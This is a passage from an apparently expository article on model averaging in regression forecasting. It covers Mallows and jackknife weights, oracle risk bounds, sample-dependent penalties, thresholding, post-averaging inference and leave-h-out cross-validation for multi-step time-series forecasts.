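$$\text{risk per observation}\le\text{oracle risk per observation}+C\sqrt{M/n},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $M$ or $n$. The square root comes from the random terms in the Mallows criterion, which, as before, cannot exceed the largest of $M$ single-model terms. Each term has a standard deviation of at most order $\sqrt n$. With no more than a limit on their variances, the largest of $M$ terms could be $\sqrt M$ times as big, and dividing by $n$ gives $\sqrt{M/n}$.

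Normal errors rarely produce such extreme values, and the largest of $M$ terms grows only like $\sqrt{\ln M}$. In 2018, Bellec assumed normal errors with a known variance and obtained a bound of order $\sqrt{(\ln M)/n}$. This bound is much better for long lists of models, but neither bound shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, even with very few models.

Peng obtained a faster rate by multiplying the oracle risk by a factor slightly above one, which approaches one as $n$ grows. The remaining excess is at most of order $M^2/n$. The factor covers most of the errors in the criterion because they are small relative to the risk when the risk is large. The rate improves on $\sqrt{M/n}$ only when $M$ is below about $n^{1/3}$, which is 6 models for 200 observations and 22 for 10,000.

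The table sets both constants to one and compares the bounds with the lowest attainable risk in the $1/j$ example. The fixed nested list has 13 models, and the grouped list has 46.

| Observations | Models | $\sqrt{M/n}$ | $M^2/n$ | Lowest risk per observation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 13 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 46 | 0.068 | 0.21 | 0.016 |
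| 1,000,000 | 13 | 0.0036 | 0.00017 | 0.074 |

The true constants are unknown, so the table shows only how the bounds change with $M$ and $n$. For thirteen inflation regressions and 200 quarters, both bounds exceed the oracle's entire risk, so they guarantee almost nothing. For all 4,096 subsets, the figures would be 4.5 and about 84,000, compared with 0.2 for Bellec's. These bounds are worst-case limits, so actual performance can be far better. In the running example, estimating one weight added only about 1 to the total risk.

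*Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, minimising the Mallows criterion attains the best possible worst-case rate for approaching the best weighted average. The result covers affine estimators, which are linear in the outcomes apart from a fixed intercept and include least squares. Peng argues that work on affine estimators misses the particular difficulty of combining estimators without intercepts, which are more common in practice. The result is therefore good evidence for Mallows weights among general methods, but a method designed for regressions might still do better.

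### When the order of the regressors is unknown

The performance of a nested list of models depends on the order in which it adds regressors. Peng and colleagues showed that an approximate order is enough if the forecaster can divide the regressors into slowly growing groups, with those in each group at least as important as those in the next. The order within a group can be arbitrary. If the coefficients also decline slowly, the nested average asymptotically matches the best average over all subsets.

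To see why order matters so much, suppose the predictors are orthogonal. The best average over all $2^p$ subsets multiplies each coefficient by the ratio of its signal to its signal plus noise. This ratio is smaller for weaker signals, so averaging nested models that add predictors from strongest signal to weakest can produce all the ratios. With twelve predictors, anyone who knew that order would need only thirteen of the 4,096 subsets.

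A forecaster generally cannot learn the order of the regressors well enough from the data. Peng and colleagues considered a forecaster who knows that the coefficients have sizes $1,2^{-\alpha},3^{-\alpha},\dots$ but not which size belongs to which regressor. For any method, some assignment of sizes to regressors makes the ratio of its risk to that of the best all-subset average go to infinity. This includes methods that rank the regressors with the same data and then average nested models in that order.

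Peng later found the exact rate. With $p$ orthogonal regressors and normal errors, no estimator can guarantee a ratio below about $2\ln p$ as $p$ grows. This bound is 9.2 for 100 regressors and 13.8 for 1,000. (The ratio's denominator includes a small term, $1/n$, to prevent division by zero when every coefficient is zero.) If $p$ is fixed but large enough, the best guarantee is a constant greater than one, so adding observations does not bring the worst-case ratio down to one.

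The difficulty arises when a few real signals are mixed with many useless regressors. If all 1,000 coefficients are zero, the largest estimate will often be more than three standard errors from zero, and the theoretical threshold is $\sqrt{2\ln1000}$, or 3.7 standard errors. A real coefficient just below this threshold looks much like the largest noise. Dropping it adds nearly $13.8\sigma^2$ to the total risk, while the oracle would keep most of it, adding less than $\sigma^2$. Keeping every estimate of that size would instead add noise from the useless regressors.

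The limit assumes that the regressors together can reproduce the true conditional means. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that a similar average, with the usual Mallows penalty, can reach a ratio of one if the lowest total risk is much larger than $p$, which can happen when every model omits something important. But in that case, as with the thirteen fixed regressions, a single regression on all $p$ regressors also has a ratio near one.

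### A heavier penalty and thresholding

Peng designed a method that attains the $2\ln p$ limit. Its candidates are the $p$ regressions with one orthogonal regressor each. Since these fits have to be added and not averaged, each weight can be anywhere between 0 and 1, with no restriction on the sum. The weights minimise

$$\Big\|y-\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_j\hat\mu_j\Big\|^2+2\sigma^2(2\ln p)\sum_{j=1}^{p}w_j ,$$

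where $\hat\mu_j$ is the fit using regressor $j$ alone. This is the Mallows criterion with its penalty multiplied by $2\ln p$, so a longer list of regressors increases the penalty on each one. If $z_j$ is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error, the solution is

$$\hat w_j=\max\left\{0,\,1-\frac{2\ln p}{z_j^2}\right\}.$$

Any coefficient within $\sqrt{2\ln p}$ standard errors of zero gets no weight, and beyond that threshold, larger coefficients are shrunk less. Breiman had proposed the same formula in 1995 as the non-negative garrotte, a method for selecting regressors.

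Two familiar thresholding rules attain the same limit. Hard thresholding drops estimates below the threshold and keeps the others unchanged, which amounts to selecting regressors. Soft thresholding moves every estimate towards zero by the threshold amount, and is what the lasso does when regressors are orthogonal. With 1,000 regressors, the methods change estimated coefficients as follows, all measured in standard errors:

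| Original estimate | Usual Mallows penalty | Peng's penalty | Soft thresholding | Hard thresholding |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 4 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 10 |

When the order is unknown, averaging has no advantage over selection in this worst-case comparison, because hard thresholding, which selects a single model, attains the same limit as Peng's average.

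The methods can still differ in typical performance. In Peng's simulations with randomly ordered coefficients, the new average and hard thresholding did better than soft thresholding, which shrinks large coefficients too much. When $p$ grew with the sample size, all three had risk ratios below $2\ln p$.

Peng also compared the methods on 209 chemical compounds, predicting a measurement from gas chromatography with 467 molecular descriptors. The regressors were principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the descriptors, ordered by how much of the descriptors' variation they capture. This order happened to suit the outcome, whose correlation with the first component was 0.94. Peng then exchanged components 1–20 with components 131–150 to see what a bad order would do. The average prediction errors over 100 random splits of the data were:

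| Method | Original order | Scrambled order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nested Mallows average | 90 | 195 |
| Average with Peng's penalty | 98 | 97 |
| Soft thresholding | 102 | 111 |
| Hard thresholding | 122 | 121 |
| Lasso on the descriptors | 125 | 103 |
| Ridge regression on the descriptors | 265 | 291 |

Only the nested average depends on the order, so the other changes reflect the random splits, which alone moved the lasso's error by 22. The nested average's small lead in the original order is therefore weak evidence of an advantage. Scrambling the order more than doubled its error, however, so a badly wrong order can raise the error far more than an informative one lowers it.

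Cui and Yang instead build the list of candidates from the data. Their method fits models on one part of the sample and chooses their weights on another. Starting from a selected model, it tries adding, deleting or replacing a regressor, recalculates all the weights for each change, and keeps the model that most improves the combination. A model that predicts poorly alone can therefore enter the list if it complements the others.

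With orthogonal regressors and suitable assumptions about the signals, the risk of this method is asymptotically no higher than that of the best all-subset average. This does not contradict Peng's limit, because that limit allows any coefficients. Cui and Yang's benchmark is also easier to reach, because its models are fitted to only part of the sample.

On 26 of 32 real data sets, their method had a lower average prediction error than all six selection methods. On the data sets with many predictors, its median improvement over the lasso was 7.5%. In their simulations, it also predicted better than nested Mallows and jackknife averaging, even though splitting the sample left fewer observations for fitting the models.

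## What happens when one candidate model is true

The growing-risk condition excludes a true candidate model of fixed size, because that model's total risk stays the same as the sample grows. When there is such a model, Mallows averaging does not move all the weight to it, even with more data.

### Mallows weights that never settle

The earlier example had two nested models with two and six coefficients, normal errors and a known variance of one. If the smaller model is true, the four extra regressors are useless, so the oracle weights are one for the smaller model and zero for the larger, which gives a risk of 2. The larger model is also unbiased, but its risk is 6.

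Let $X$ be the amount by which the four extra regressors reduce the sum of squared residuals. These regressors fit only noise, so $X$ has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom at every sample size. The inverse-$F$ rule gives the smaller model a weight of $\hat w=\min\{1,4/X\}$. The smaller model gets all the weight when $X$ is at most 4, which happens in 59% of samples. In the other 41%, the larger model gets some of the weight, such as half when $X=8$.

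The two fits differ by a vector of squared length $X$, and the average moves a fraction $1-\hat w$ of the way towards the larger model, which adds $(1-\hat w)^2X$ to the loss. The expected loss is therefore

$$2+\int_4^\infty\Big(1-\frac4x\Big)^2x\,\frac{x\,e^{-x/2}}{4}\,dx=2+4e^{-2}\approx2.54 .$$

This formula does not depend on the sample size, so the Mallows average has 1.27 times the oracle's risk whether there are a hundred observations or a million.

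Averaging adds little error in absolute terms. With 100 observations, the expected squared errors for a second set of outcomes sum to 102.5 for the Mallows average, 102 for the true model and 106 for the larger model. Averaging is still better than Mallows selection, which picks the larger model in 9% of samples and has a risk of 2.95, compared with about 2.5 for the average. Even if the larger model had hundreds of useless regressors, averaging the two models would add only about 1 to the true model's risk.

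The ratio also improves if the true model is larger. With 50 coefficients in the true model and 54 in the other, it is 50.54/50, or about 1.01. Xu and Zhang prove a general version for a true model that gains coefficients as the sample grows. Mallows averaging is then asymptotically optimal, under some further conditions, if the ratio of the number of coefficients in the largest candidate to the number in the true model tends to one.

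In *Inference After Model Averaging in Linear Regression Models*, Zhang and Liu (2018) show that, for longer nested lists with fixed coefficients, both Mallows and jackknife averaging give under-fitted models zero weight in the limit. The weights on the true model and the over-fitted ones remain random. *Estimation of Directed Acyclic Graphs by Frequentist Model Averaging* (2026) finds the same behaviour when the candidates are networks of directed links between variables. With the usual penalty, networks with superfluous links keep some weight.

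### A penalty that grows with the sample

Replace the 2 in the Mallows penalty with a penalty factor $\phi$, so that the criterion becomes

$$\|y-\hat\mu(w)\|^2+\phi\,\sigma^2k(w).$$

In the example, the weight on the smaller model is now $\min\{1,2\phi/X\}$, and the same calculation gives a total risk of $2+4e^{-\phi}$. If the penalty factor $\phi$ is fixed, the excess risk over the oracle does not shrink as the sample grows. With BIC's factor of $\ln n$, the excess is $4/n$, which is 0.04 for 100 observations and soon becomes negligible as $n$ increases.

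Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Parsimonious Model Averaging With a Diverging Number of Parameters*, recommend this $\ln n$ penalty. They prove that if the penalty factor goes to infinity, every over-fitted model gets exactly zero weight with probability approaching one. If the factor also grows slowly enough relative to $n$, the weight on under-fitted models vanishes too. The smallest correct model then gets all the weight in the limit, and the average sets the coefficients of useless regressors to zero. Smoothed BIC weights also concentrate on the true model, but parsimonious model averaging chooses its weights by minimising a criterion for the whole combination.

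Fang, Yuan and Tian (2022), in *An Asymptotic Theory for Least Squares Model Averaging with Nested Models*, show that when every candidate is under-fitted, the weight on the largest model tends to one. When the candidates include the true model, a penalty factor that grows at a suitable rate moves all the weight to that model, while Mallows averaging of models with fixed sizes keeps some weight on over-fitted ones.

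A penalty factor of 2 is usually better in the first scenario, and $\ln n$ is usually better in the second. BIC's heavier penalty can perform much worse in the first scenario, as the earlier list of nested models with slowly declining coefficients showed.

Zhang and colleagues also prove asymptotic optimality when all the models are wrong, but only if $\phi$ times the number of regressors is small relative to the lowest attainable risk. For nested models, this means the largest model's estimation variance is negligible compared with the squared bias that every candidate shares. Using the largest model alone would then also be asymptotically optimal, so the theorem is little help in choosing the penalty.

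Their simulations, which are more informative, used sample sizes from 100 to 600 and a nested list whose order was estimated from the data. When the list could contain the true model, Mallows averaging usually had the lowest error with 100 observations, and the $\ln n$ penalty usually did with 400 or 600. In a second design, sine and cosine terms made every candidate wrong, but the $\ln n$ penalty still beat Mallows averaging in every setting except some with 100 observations.

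This seems to contradict the advice to use a factor of 2 when all the models are wrong, but in the second design a small model was still the best approximation on the list. Many of the regressors were useless, and no linear regression could have used them to approximate the missing curves. The number of useless regressors probably matters more for the choice of penalty than whether any model is exactly true.

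A heavier penalty can also give a simpler forecast with little loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene in 120 rats from the activity of 100 to 500 other genes. Over random splits of the data, Mallows averaging and the heavier $\ln n$ penalty had almost the same median squared error, but the median number of genes used was 19 to 24 with Mallows averaging and 9 to 13 with the $\ln n$ penalty.

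### Choosing the penalty by cross-validation

A forecaster rarely knows which scenario applies. Fang, Yang and Tian (2022), in *Cross-validation for selecting the penalty factor in least squares model averaging*, propose choosing the penalty factor by cross-validation and report that the resulting average is asymptotically optimal in both scenarios. The simplest form of cross-validation computes the weights under each penalty from one part of the sample, then keeps the penalty whose combination better predicts the other part.

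A simple split into halves would be unreliable when a true model is on the list. Suppose the $\ln n$ penalty selects the true model and the Mallows penalty gives some weight to the larger one. If $D$ is the squared distance between the two fits in the estimation half, their expected difference in total squared error on the other half is also about $D$. But noise in the held-out outcomes gives that difference a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt D$ when the error variance is one. Since $D$ is typically around 1, the standard deviation is about twice the expected difference.

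Holding out more cases helps because the difference grows in proportion to their number, while the noise grows only with its square root. A reliable choice needs a held-out part many times larger than the part used for estimation, which would leave few of the 200 quarters of inflation data for fitting the models. Fang, Yang and Tian call their procedure "non-trivial", and this difficulty is probably one reason a standard split would not work.

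### Why the true model may not minimise the loss

Xu and Zhang found that with the $\ln n$ penalty and a true model of fixed size, asymptotic optimality holds for risk but not for loss. One would expect it to hold for both if all the weight goes to the true model.

The example has three nested models with one, two and three coefficients, of which the second is true. The estimate of the second coefficient is too far from zero in about half of all samples. In those samples, a small weight on the one-coefficient model would shrink the estimate to the true value and remove that coefficient's contribution to the loss. The required weight is of order $1/\sqrt n$, but it changes the loss by an amount that does not shrink with $n$, because the loss is summed over all the observations.

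In the other half of samples, the estimate is too close to zero, and the true model alone has the lowest loss. A forecaster cannot tell from the data which case applies, because that depends on the unobserved errors. In large samples where shrinking helps, the lowest loss averages half of the true model's loss. Asymptotic loss optimality requires the weights to match the lowest loss as the sample grows, and the $\ln n$ weights cannot.

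Oracle weights for risk are the same in every sample, so they cannot use this hindsight. The lowest risk in the example is

$$2\sigma^2\left[1-\frac{\sigma^2}{2(n\beta_2^2+\sigma^2)}\right],$$

where $\beta_2$ is the second coefficient. The true model's risk is $2\sigma^2$, so the gap disappears as $n$ grows.

Fang, Yuan and Tian had reached the opposite conclusion about loss because they restricted the permitted weights to make their proof easier. They required the total weight on under-fitted models to be either zero or at least a specified minimum, which excluded the tiny weights that reduce the loss. Hansen's grid of weights in multiples of $1/N$ also excludes them.

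Xu and Zhang ran simulations with eleven nested models and samples of up to 50,000 observations. The true model had five coefficients. The average loss ratio stayed above 1.5 with the $\ln n$ penalty and above 2 with Mallows weights. The risk ratio approached 1 with the $\ln n$ penalty and settled near 1.08 with Mallows weights.

These risk ratios use $R(\hat w)$ rather than the expected loss. In the two-model example, the average ratio is 1.12 with $R(\hat w)$ and 1.27 with the expected loss. The first is lower because $R(\hat w)$ doesn't account for the larger model getting weight in the samples where its useless regressors have fitted the most noise. The expected loss is the better measure for a forecaster concerned with average accuracy.

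### Coefficients that are hard to distinguish from zero

So far the extra regressors have been either useless or, in a large enough sample, obviously relevant. The difficult case in between is a coefficient equal to $\delta/\sqrt n$, whose signal is proportional to $n(\delta/\sqrt n)^2=\delta^2$ and stays the same as the sample grows. Squared bias and variance are then of the same order, as Liu (2014) explains in *Distribution Theory of the Least Squares Averaging Estimator*. If coefficients shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, the full model is eventually best, and if they shrink faster, the smallest model is.

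Hjort and Claeskens based their 2003 theory of averaging on this intermediate case. The assumption that effects shrink as the sample grows is a mathematical device that keeps the choice between models difficult in the limit. Critics questioned its realism, since the effect of unemployment on inflation, for example, does not shrink as more data arrive. Hansen notes that if the errors are normal with known variance, results derived this way hold exactly in finite samples.

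The table gives the total risk in the two-model example for different signals in the four extra regressors. The larger model has no bias, and its risk is always 6.

| Signal in the added block | Smaller model | Oracle average | Mallows average | $\ln n$ penalty, $n=100$ | $\ln n$ penalty, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
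| 8 | 10.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.4 | 9.5 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 102.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

If the regressors are useless, the $\ln n$ penalty lowers risk by about half a unit compared with Mallows averaging. If their signal is 16, it raises risk by 2.3 units with 100 observations and by 8 with 10,000. A conventional 5% test would detect that signal in about nine out of ten samples, but with 10,000 observations the $\ln n$ penalty gives the larger model zero weight in nearly half of samples.

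The worst-case loss keeps increasing as $n$ grows, because the penalty screens out ever stronger signals. The theorem that the $\ln n$ weights find the true model still holds, because for any fixed non-zero coefficients the signal grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually exceeds the penalty. The theorem does not bound the sample size this takes, which is larger for smaller coefficients.

Choosing the penalty from the data cannot remove the conflict entirely. Yang proved in 2005 that no method can both find the true model reliably and attain the best rate for worst-case risk. Fang, Yang and Tian's optimality result can still hold in both of their scenarios because it concerns one fixed truth at a time.

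Mallows averaging does moderately worse than the oracle for intermediate signals. At a signal of 8, the ratio is 1.21 at every sample size. Liu proves that with coefficients of order $1/\sqrt n$, both Mallows and jackknife weights stay random in the limit and are not asymptotically optimal. The data cannot determine $\delta$ precisely because its natural estimate, $\sqrt n$ times the estimated coefficient, is unbiased in large samples but does not become less noisy as $n$ grows.

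Liu instead chooses weights for a particular quantity of interest, such as one coefficient. He estimates the mean squared error of the averaged estimate of that quantity, using the noisy estimate in place of $\delta$, and chooses the weights that minimise it. In Liu's simulations, this method generally had lower error than the other averaging methods, including Mallows and jackknife averaging. In *Model Averaging in Predictive Regressions*, Liu and Kuo (2016) adapt the approach to forecasting. They derive an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the combination's risk, use it to choose the weights, and apply the method to stock returns.

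### Why groups of four beat the full model

Mallows averaging is never worse than the larger model at any signal value in the table, though it is better by less than 0.05 at 16 and 100. This follows from the James–Stein form of the two-model average and depends on having four extra regressors.

Suppose the larger model adds $k$ regressors and the error variance is one. The average multiplies the added block of the fit, whose squared length is $X$, by $1-c/X$, or by zero if $X<c$. By James–Stein theory, this shrinkage has lower risk than the unshrunk estimate for every possible signal if $0<c\le 2(k-2)$. The Mallows rule uses $c=k$, which satisfies this condition only if $k\ge 4$.

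We can see what goes wrong with fewer regressors from the risk formula. Stein's lemma, an identity for normal variables that removes the unknown signal from the calculation, gives the risk contributed by the added block as

$$k-k(k-4)\,E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{X>k\}}{X}\right]-E\big[(2k-X)\,\mathbf 1\{X\le k\}\big].$$

The larger model's block has a risk of $k$. The last term always reduces the risk and comes from samples in which the average drops the block completely. With four regressors, the middle term is zero, so only the last term lowers the average's risk below $k$. With more than four, the middle term reduces the risk further.

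With one, two or three regressors, the middle term adds risk. When the signal is strong, $X$ is rarely below $k$, so the last term is too small to offset it. For example, if the larger model adds one regressor whose coefficient is two standard errors from zero, averaging gives the block a risk of about 1.45, compared with 1 in the larger model.

The $\ln n$ penalty uses $c=\tfrac12k\ln n$, which is 9.2 with four regressors and 100 observations, far above the limit of 4. Averaging with this penalty is therefore not guaranteed to do as well as the full model, and the table shows how large the loss can be.

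Hansen extends the result to longer nested lists. If the errors have equal variance and each model adds at least four regressors to the one before, Mallows averaging has lower asymptotic risk than the full regression, whatever the coefficients. The smallest model can have any number of coefficients, and the groups of regressors can be added in any order, though a good order increases the gain. With only two models, the four-regressor minimum is also necessary, but it is unclear whether this is true of longer lists.

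Someone forecasting inflation could therefore put the twelve predictors into three groups of four and average models with 1, 5, 9 and 13 coefficients. Adding predictors one at a time allows more combinations, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Hansen's sufficient condition requires larger groups of regressors when the error variances are unequal. Let $r$ be the highest conditional error variance divided by the lowest. With the ordinary Mallows penalty, the condition is that $r$ is below 2 and each group has at least $4r/(2-r)$ regressors, which is twelve when $r=1.5$. With Liu and Okui's heteroskedasticity-robust penalty, $4r$ regressors per group are enough, which is six when $r=1.5$.

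Hansen tested the grouping rule with twelve regressors and samples of 50 to 1,000. The grouped average had lower error than the full regression throughout, while the ungrouped average was sometimes worse. Grouping also reduced the error of Mallows averaging in most settings. Smoothed BIC was erratic, with very high errors in some settings, and it performed worse in larger samples.

Hansen then reversed the order of the regressors, which should be the worst case for a nested list. The grouped average still beat the full regression. It performed almost exactly like James–Stein shrinkage of the full model towards a constant, because nearly all the weight went to the smallest and largest models. This is reassuring for a forecaster who has ranked the predictors poorly, but the comparison is only with the full regression, which would be easy to beat on a list with hundreds of useless predictors.

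### Confidence intervals after averaging

A conventional 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of an estimate and assumes that the estimate is approximately normal. An average with estimated weights may not be close to normal, even in a large sample. For example, when the smaller of the two models is true, Mallows averaging estimates the four extra coefficients as exactly zero in 59% of samples, and its estimates are scattered around zero in the rest.

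The usual standard error also treats the weights as fixed. Liu shows that when coefficients are of order $1/\sqrt n$, the averaged estimate divided by its standard error has a non-normal distribution that depends on $\delta$. The data cannot determine $\delta$, so the forecaster cannot simulate that distribution. In Liu's experiments, conventional intervals generally contained the true value too rarely.

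To remedy this, Liu, following Hjort and Claeskens, subtracts an estimate of the average's bias and uses the full model's standard error. The resulting interval has the correct coverage in large samples, but its centre has the same limiting distribution as the full model's estimate. The interval is therefore essentially the one the full model would give, and the accuracy gained by averaging does not make it shorter.

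Zhang and Liu instead keep the coefficients fixed as the sample grows. The limiting distribution is still not normal, but it no longer involves $\delta$, so they can build an interval by simulating the random weights and estimates together. Their intervals reached the intended coverage in experiments. *Post-averaging inference for optimal model averaging estimator in generalized linear models* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) proposes simulation-based intervals for models such as logistic regression, where the limiting distribution depends on the penalty.

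Zhang, Zou and colleagues prove that when a correct model is on the list, their averaged coefficients under the $\ln n$ penalty are asymptotically normal, as if the forecaster had known the smallest correct model from the start. This would make inference much easier, but the approximation can fail badly for weak coefficients. At a signal of 16 and 10,000 observations, the average drops the relevant block in nearly half of samples, so its estimates are far from normal. Pötscher showed in 2006 that no method can estimate the distribution of an averaged estimate with uniform accuracy over all possible coefficients, so the difficulty is not specific to this penalty.

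Forecasters often need an interval for the next outcome rather than for a coefficient. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (Qu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) uses conformal inference, which tests possible values of the outcome one at a time. For each value, the method adds the new case to the sample with that outcome, refits the models, recalculates the weights, and checks whether the new residual is unusually large compared with the others. The interval contains the values that pass this check. Repeating the weighting step for each value accounts for the uncertainty in the weights. The method also allows every candidate model to be wrong.

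## Time series: dependent data, longer horizons and changing relationships

Inflation this quarter depends on inflation last quarter, so a forecaster usually wants past values among the predictors. Most of the theorems so far assume fixed regressors or independent observations, and neither assumption suits a regression on a series' own past. The forecaster also wants to predict the next value, whereas the Mallows and jackknife criteria estimate error over the observations already in the sample.

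### From the sample to the next quarter

With fixed regressors and equal error variances, the expected Mallows criterion is the total risk plus $n\sigma^2$. Hansen argued in 2008 that this is still approximately true for a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, and that the criterion therefore also estimates the one-step MSFE. His argument requires errors that have constant variance and cannot be predicted from the past.

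If a regressor is last quarter's outcome, it contains last quarter's error, so the projection matrix $P(w)$ depends on the errors and $E[e'P(w)e]$ no longer equals $\sigma^2k(w)$ exactly. But each error is still unpredictable given its own regressors, so a central limit theorem applies to $X_m'e$. In large samples, $e'P_me$ is distributed approximately as $\sigma^2$ times a chi-squared variable with $k_m$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $k_m$. The usual penalty is therefore right in the limit for a fixed list of models and fixed weights.

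The other cross-term, $2e'(I-P(w))\mu$, has mean zero when the regressors are fixed but may not when they include lagged outcomes, and Hansen leaves it out of the approximation. Cheng and Hansen (2015), in *Forecasting with factor-augmented regression*, later showed that this term, divided by $\sqrt n$, has a limiting distribution with mean zero. This is reassuring, but when the models are misspecified the term itself grows like $\sqrt n$, so a bias too small to appear in that limit could still be as large as the penalty.

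The last step is to go from the sample to next quarter's forecast. Its excess error depends on the errors in the estimated coefficients and on next quarter's predictors. Hansen treats the two as independent, which is nearly true in a large sample because the latest observations have little influence on the estimates. Under stationarity, next quarter's predictors have the same distribution as past ones, so the expected excess error is about $R(w)/n$.

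None of this shows that the weights minimising the criterion are close to the best ones. A proof would have to control the random terms for all permitted weights at once, and Li's method relies on inequalities that assume independent errors and fixed matrices. Ing and Wei proved in 2005 that AIC and the Mallows criterion select an asymptotically optimal number of lags for an autoregression, which is a regression of a series on its own past values. Their result covers one-step forecasts of a process with infinitely many lags and independent errors. Hansen conjectured that it extends from selection to averaging, but left the proof to future research.

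### Maximum regret in Hansen's simulations

Hansen compared eleven methods in two simulation designs, using 20,000 samples of 200 observations for each setting. The first design has twelve predictors and thirteen nested regressions, like the inflation example. Each predictor follows an autoregression with a coefficient of 0.5. The true regression coefficients follow one of eight patterns, six of which decline along the list of predictors, and the population $R^2$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.9.

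In the second design, the outcome is a weighted sum of present and past shocks, with weight $(1+j)^\alpha\beta^j$ on the shock $j$ periods ago. Hansen used four values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.9. The candidates are autoregressions with 0 to 12 lags.

A method's regret in one setting is its MSFE minus the lowest MSFE among the eleven methods there. Its maximum regret is its largest regret across all the settings in a design. Hansen multiplies regret by $n/\sigma^2$, which puts it in the same units as total risk when $\sigma^2=1$. With 200 observations, a regret of 2 means that the method's MSFE exceeds the lowest by 1% of the error variance.

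| Method | Regression design | Autoregression design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mallows averaging | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Smoothed AIC | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, non-negative weights summing to one | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| AIC selection | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Selection by past forecast errors | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Smoothed BIC | 14.8 | 2.7 |
| BIC selection | 20.1 | 4.1 |
| Granger–Ramanathan, unrestricted | 37.1 | 31.2 |
| Bates–Granger, inverse variances | 70.0 | 3.0 |
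| Median forecast | 145.0 | 3.3 |
| Equal weights | 146.0 | 100.0 |

The Mallows average was never worse than the best method by more than 1.3% of the error variance. Smoothed BIC and the Bates–Granger weights beat it in some settings but did much worse in others. Equal weights fail in the first design because they multiply the contribution of predictor $j$ by about $(13-j)/13$, no matter how strong that predictor's signal is.

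Maximum regret depends on which settings the experimenter includes, and including an $R^2$ above 0.9 would have made equal weights look even worse. The experiments also provide only limited evidence about misspecified models, because the largest regression in the first design is the true model, and the series in the second design is exactly an autoregression with one lag when $\alpha=0$ and two lags when $\alpha=1$. However, Hansen repeated the first design with at most six predictors in any model and got similar results.

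### When forecast errors overlap

Quarterly forecasts of inflation over the coming year have overlapping errors, because a surprise in one quarter affects four consecutive errors. More generally, forecast errors at horizon $h$ are correlated with those up to $h-1$ periods away, even if the model is correct.

Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, worked out what this does to the penalty. Let $x_t$ be the predictors at time $t$, $e_{t+h}$ the error in forecasting $h$ periods ahead, and $\hat\sigma^2$ the mean squared residual. Then

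$$\mathrm{MSFE}\approx E(\hat\sigma^2)+\frac{2\sigma^2B}{n},\qquad B=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(Q^{-1}\Omega)}{\sigma^2},$$

$$Q=E(x_tx_t'),\qquad \Omega=\sum_{j=-(h-1)}^{h-1}E\big(x_tx_{t-j}'\,e_{t+h}\,e_{t+h-j}\big).$$

For one-step forecasts with equal error variances, only the term with $j=0$ remains and $B$ equals $k$, the number of coefficients. At longer horizons $B$ is usually larger. If both a predictor and the errors are persistent, a run of positive errors can coincide with a run of high values of the predictor, so that a few shocks look like a relationship between the predictor and the variable being forecast.

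In Hansen's example, each predictor follows a separate autoregression with coefficient $\rho$ and is independent of the errors, and each error is an equally weighted sum of $h$ shocks. The formula becomes

$$B=k\left[1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\rho^{\,j}\Big(1-\frac jh\Big)\right].$$

At a horizon of $h=4$ quarters, each coefficient should count as 1 if $\rho=0$, 2.1 if $\rho=0.5$ and 3.5 if $\rho=0.9$. The count approaches $h$ as $\rho$ approaches 1. Under AIC, the Mallows criterion and leave-one-out cross-validation, each coefficient counts as only about 1, so large models get too much weight when $\rho>0$.

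In the running example, the larger model adds four regressors with a signal of 8. If these regressors have $\rho=0.9$ and the horizon is four quarters, the noise in the added block is 14.1 instead of 4, and the oracle weight on the smaller model rises from 0.33 to 0.64. At the expected difference in squared residuals, the Mallows formula gives the smaller model a weight of only $4/22.1$, or 0.18. If the smaller model has a constant and one equally persistent predictor, this wrong penalty gives the Mallows combination a risk of 21.2, which is higher than the 19.5 from using the smaller model alone. The oracle combination has a risk of 16.6.

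### Leaving out the neighbours

Hansen's remedy is leave-$h$-out cross-validation. To predict observation $t$, the forecaster drops that observation and the $h-1$ on each side of it, $2h-1$ in all, and fits the models to the rest. For quarterly forecasts of yearly inflation, $h=4$, so the forecaster drops seven quarters at a time. No remaining error is correlated with the one left out, so the jackknife argument for omitting the penalty holds again. Choosing the weights to minimise the combination's sum of squared leave-$h$-out errors is still a quadratic programme.

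The leverage shortcut also extends to leave-$h$-out errors, so the forecaster can compute them without refitting any model. Let $\hat e_{t:h}$ contain the ordinary residuals of the $2h-1$ dropped observations, and let $P_{t,h}$ be the corresponding block of the projection matrix. The leave-$h$-out error is the middle element of $(I-P_{t,h})^{-1}\hat e_{t:h}$.

Cheng and Hansen give another reason to use this criterion, which is that the error of a real forecast is a leave-$h$-out error. At time $T$, the latest outcome available for estimation is $y_T$, which is paired with predictors from time $T-h$, so the forecast of $y_{T+h}$ comes from a fit without the overlapping observations. However, in the middle of the sample, cross-validation also fits the models to later observations, which a real forecaster does not have.

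Hansen's paper is a preliminary draft with sketched proofs. Its theorem, as stated, guarantees only that the difference between the expected criterion and the MSFE goes to zero. This is too weak to rank models, because the penalties are also of order $1/n$. The sketched proof gives a remainder of order $n^{-3/2}$, which would be small enough.

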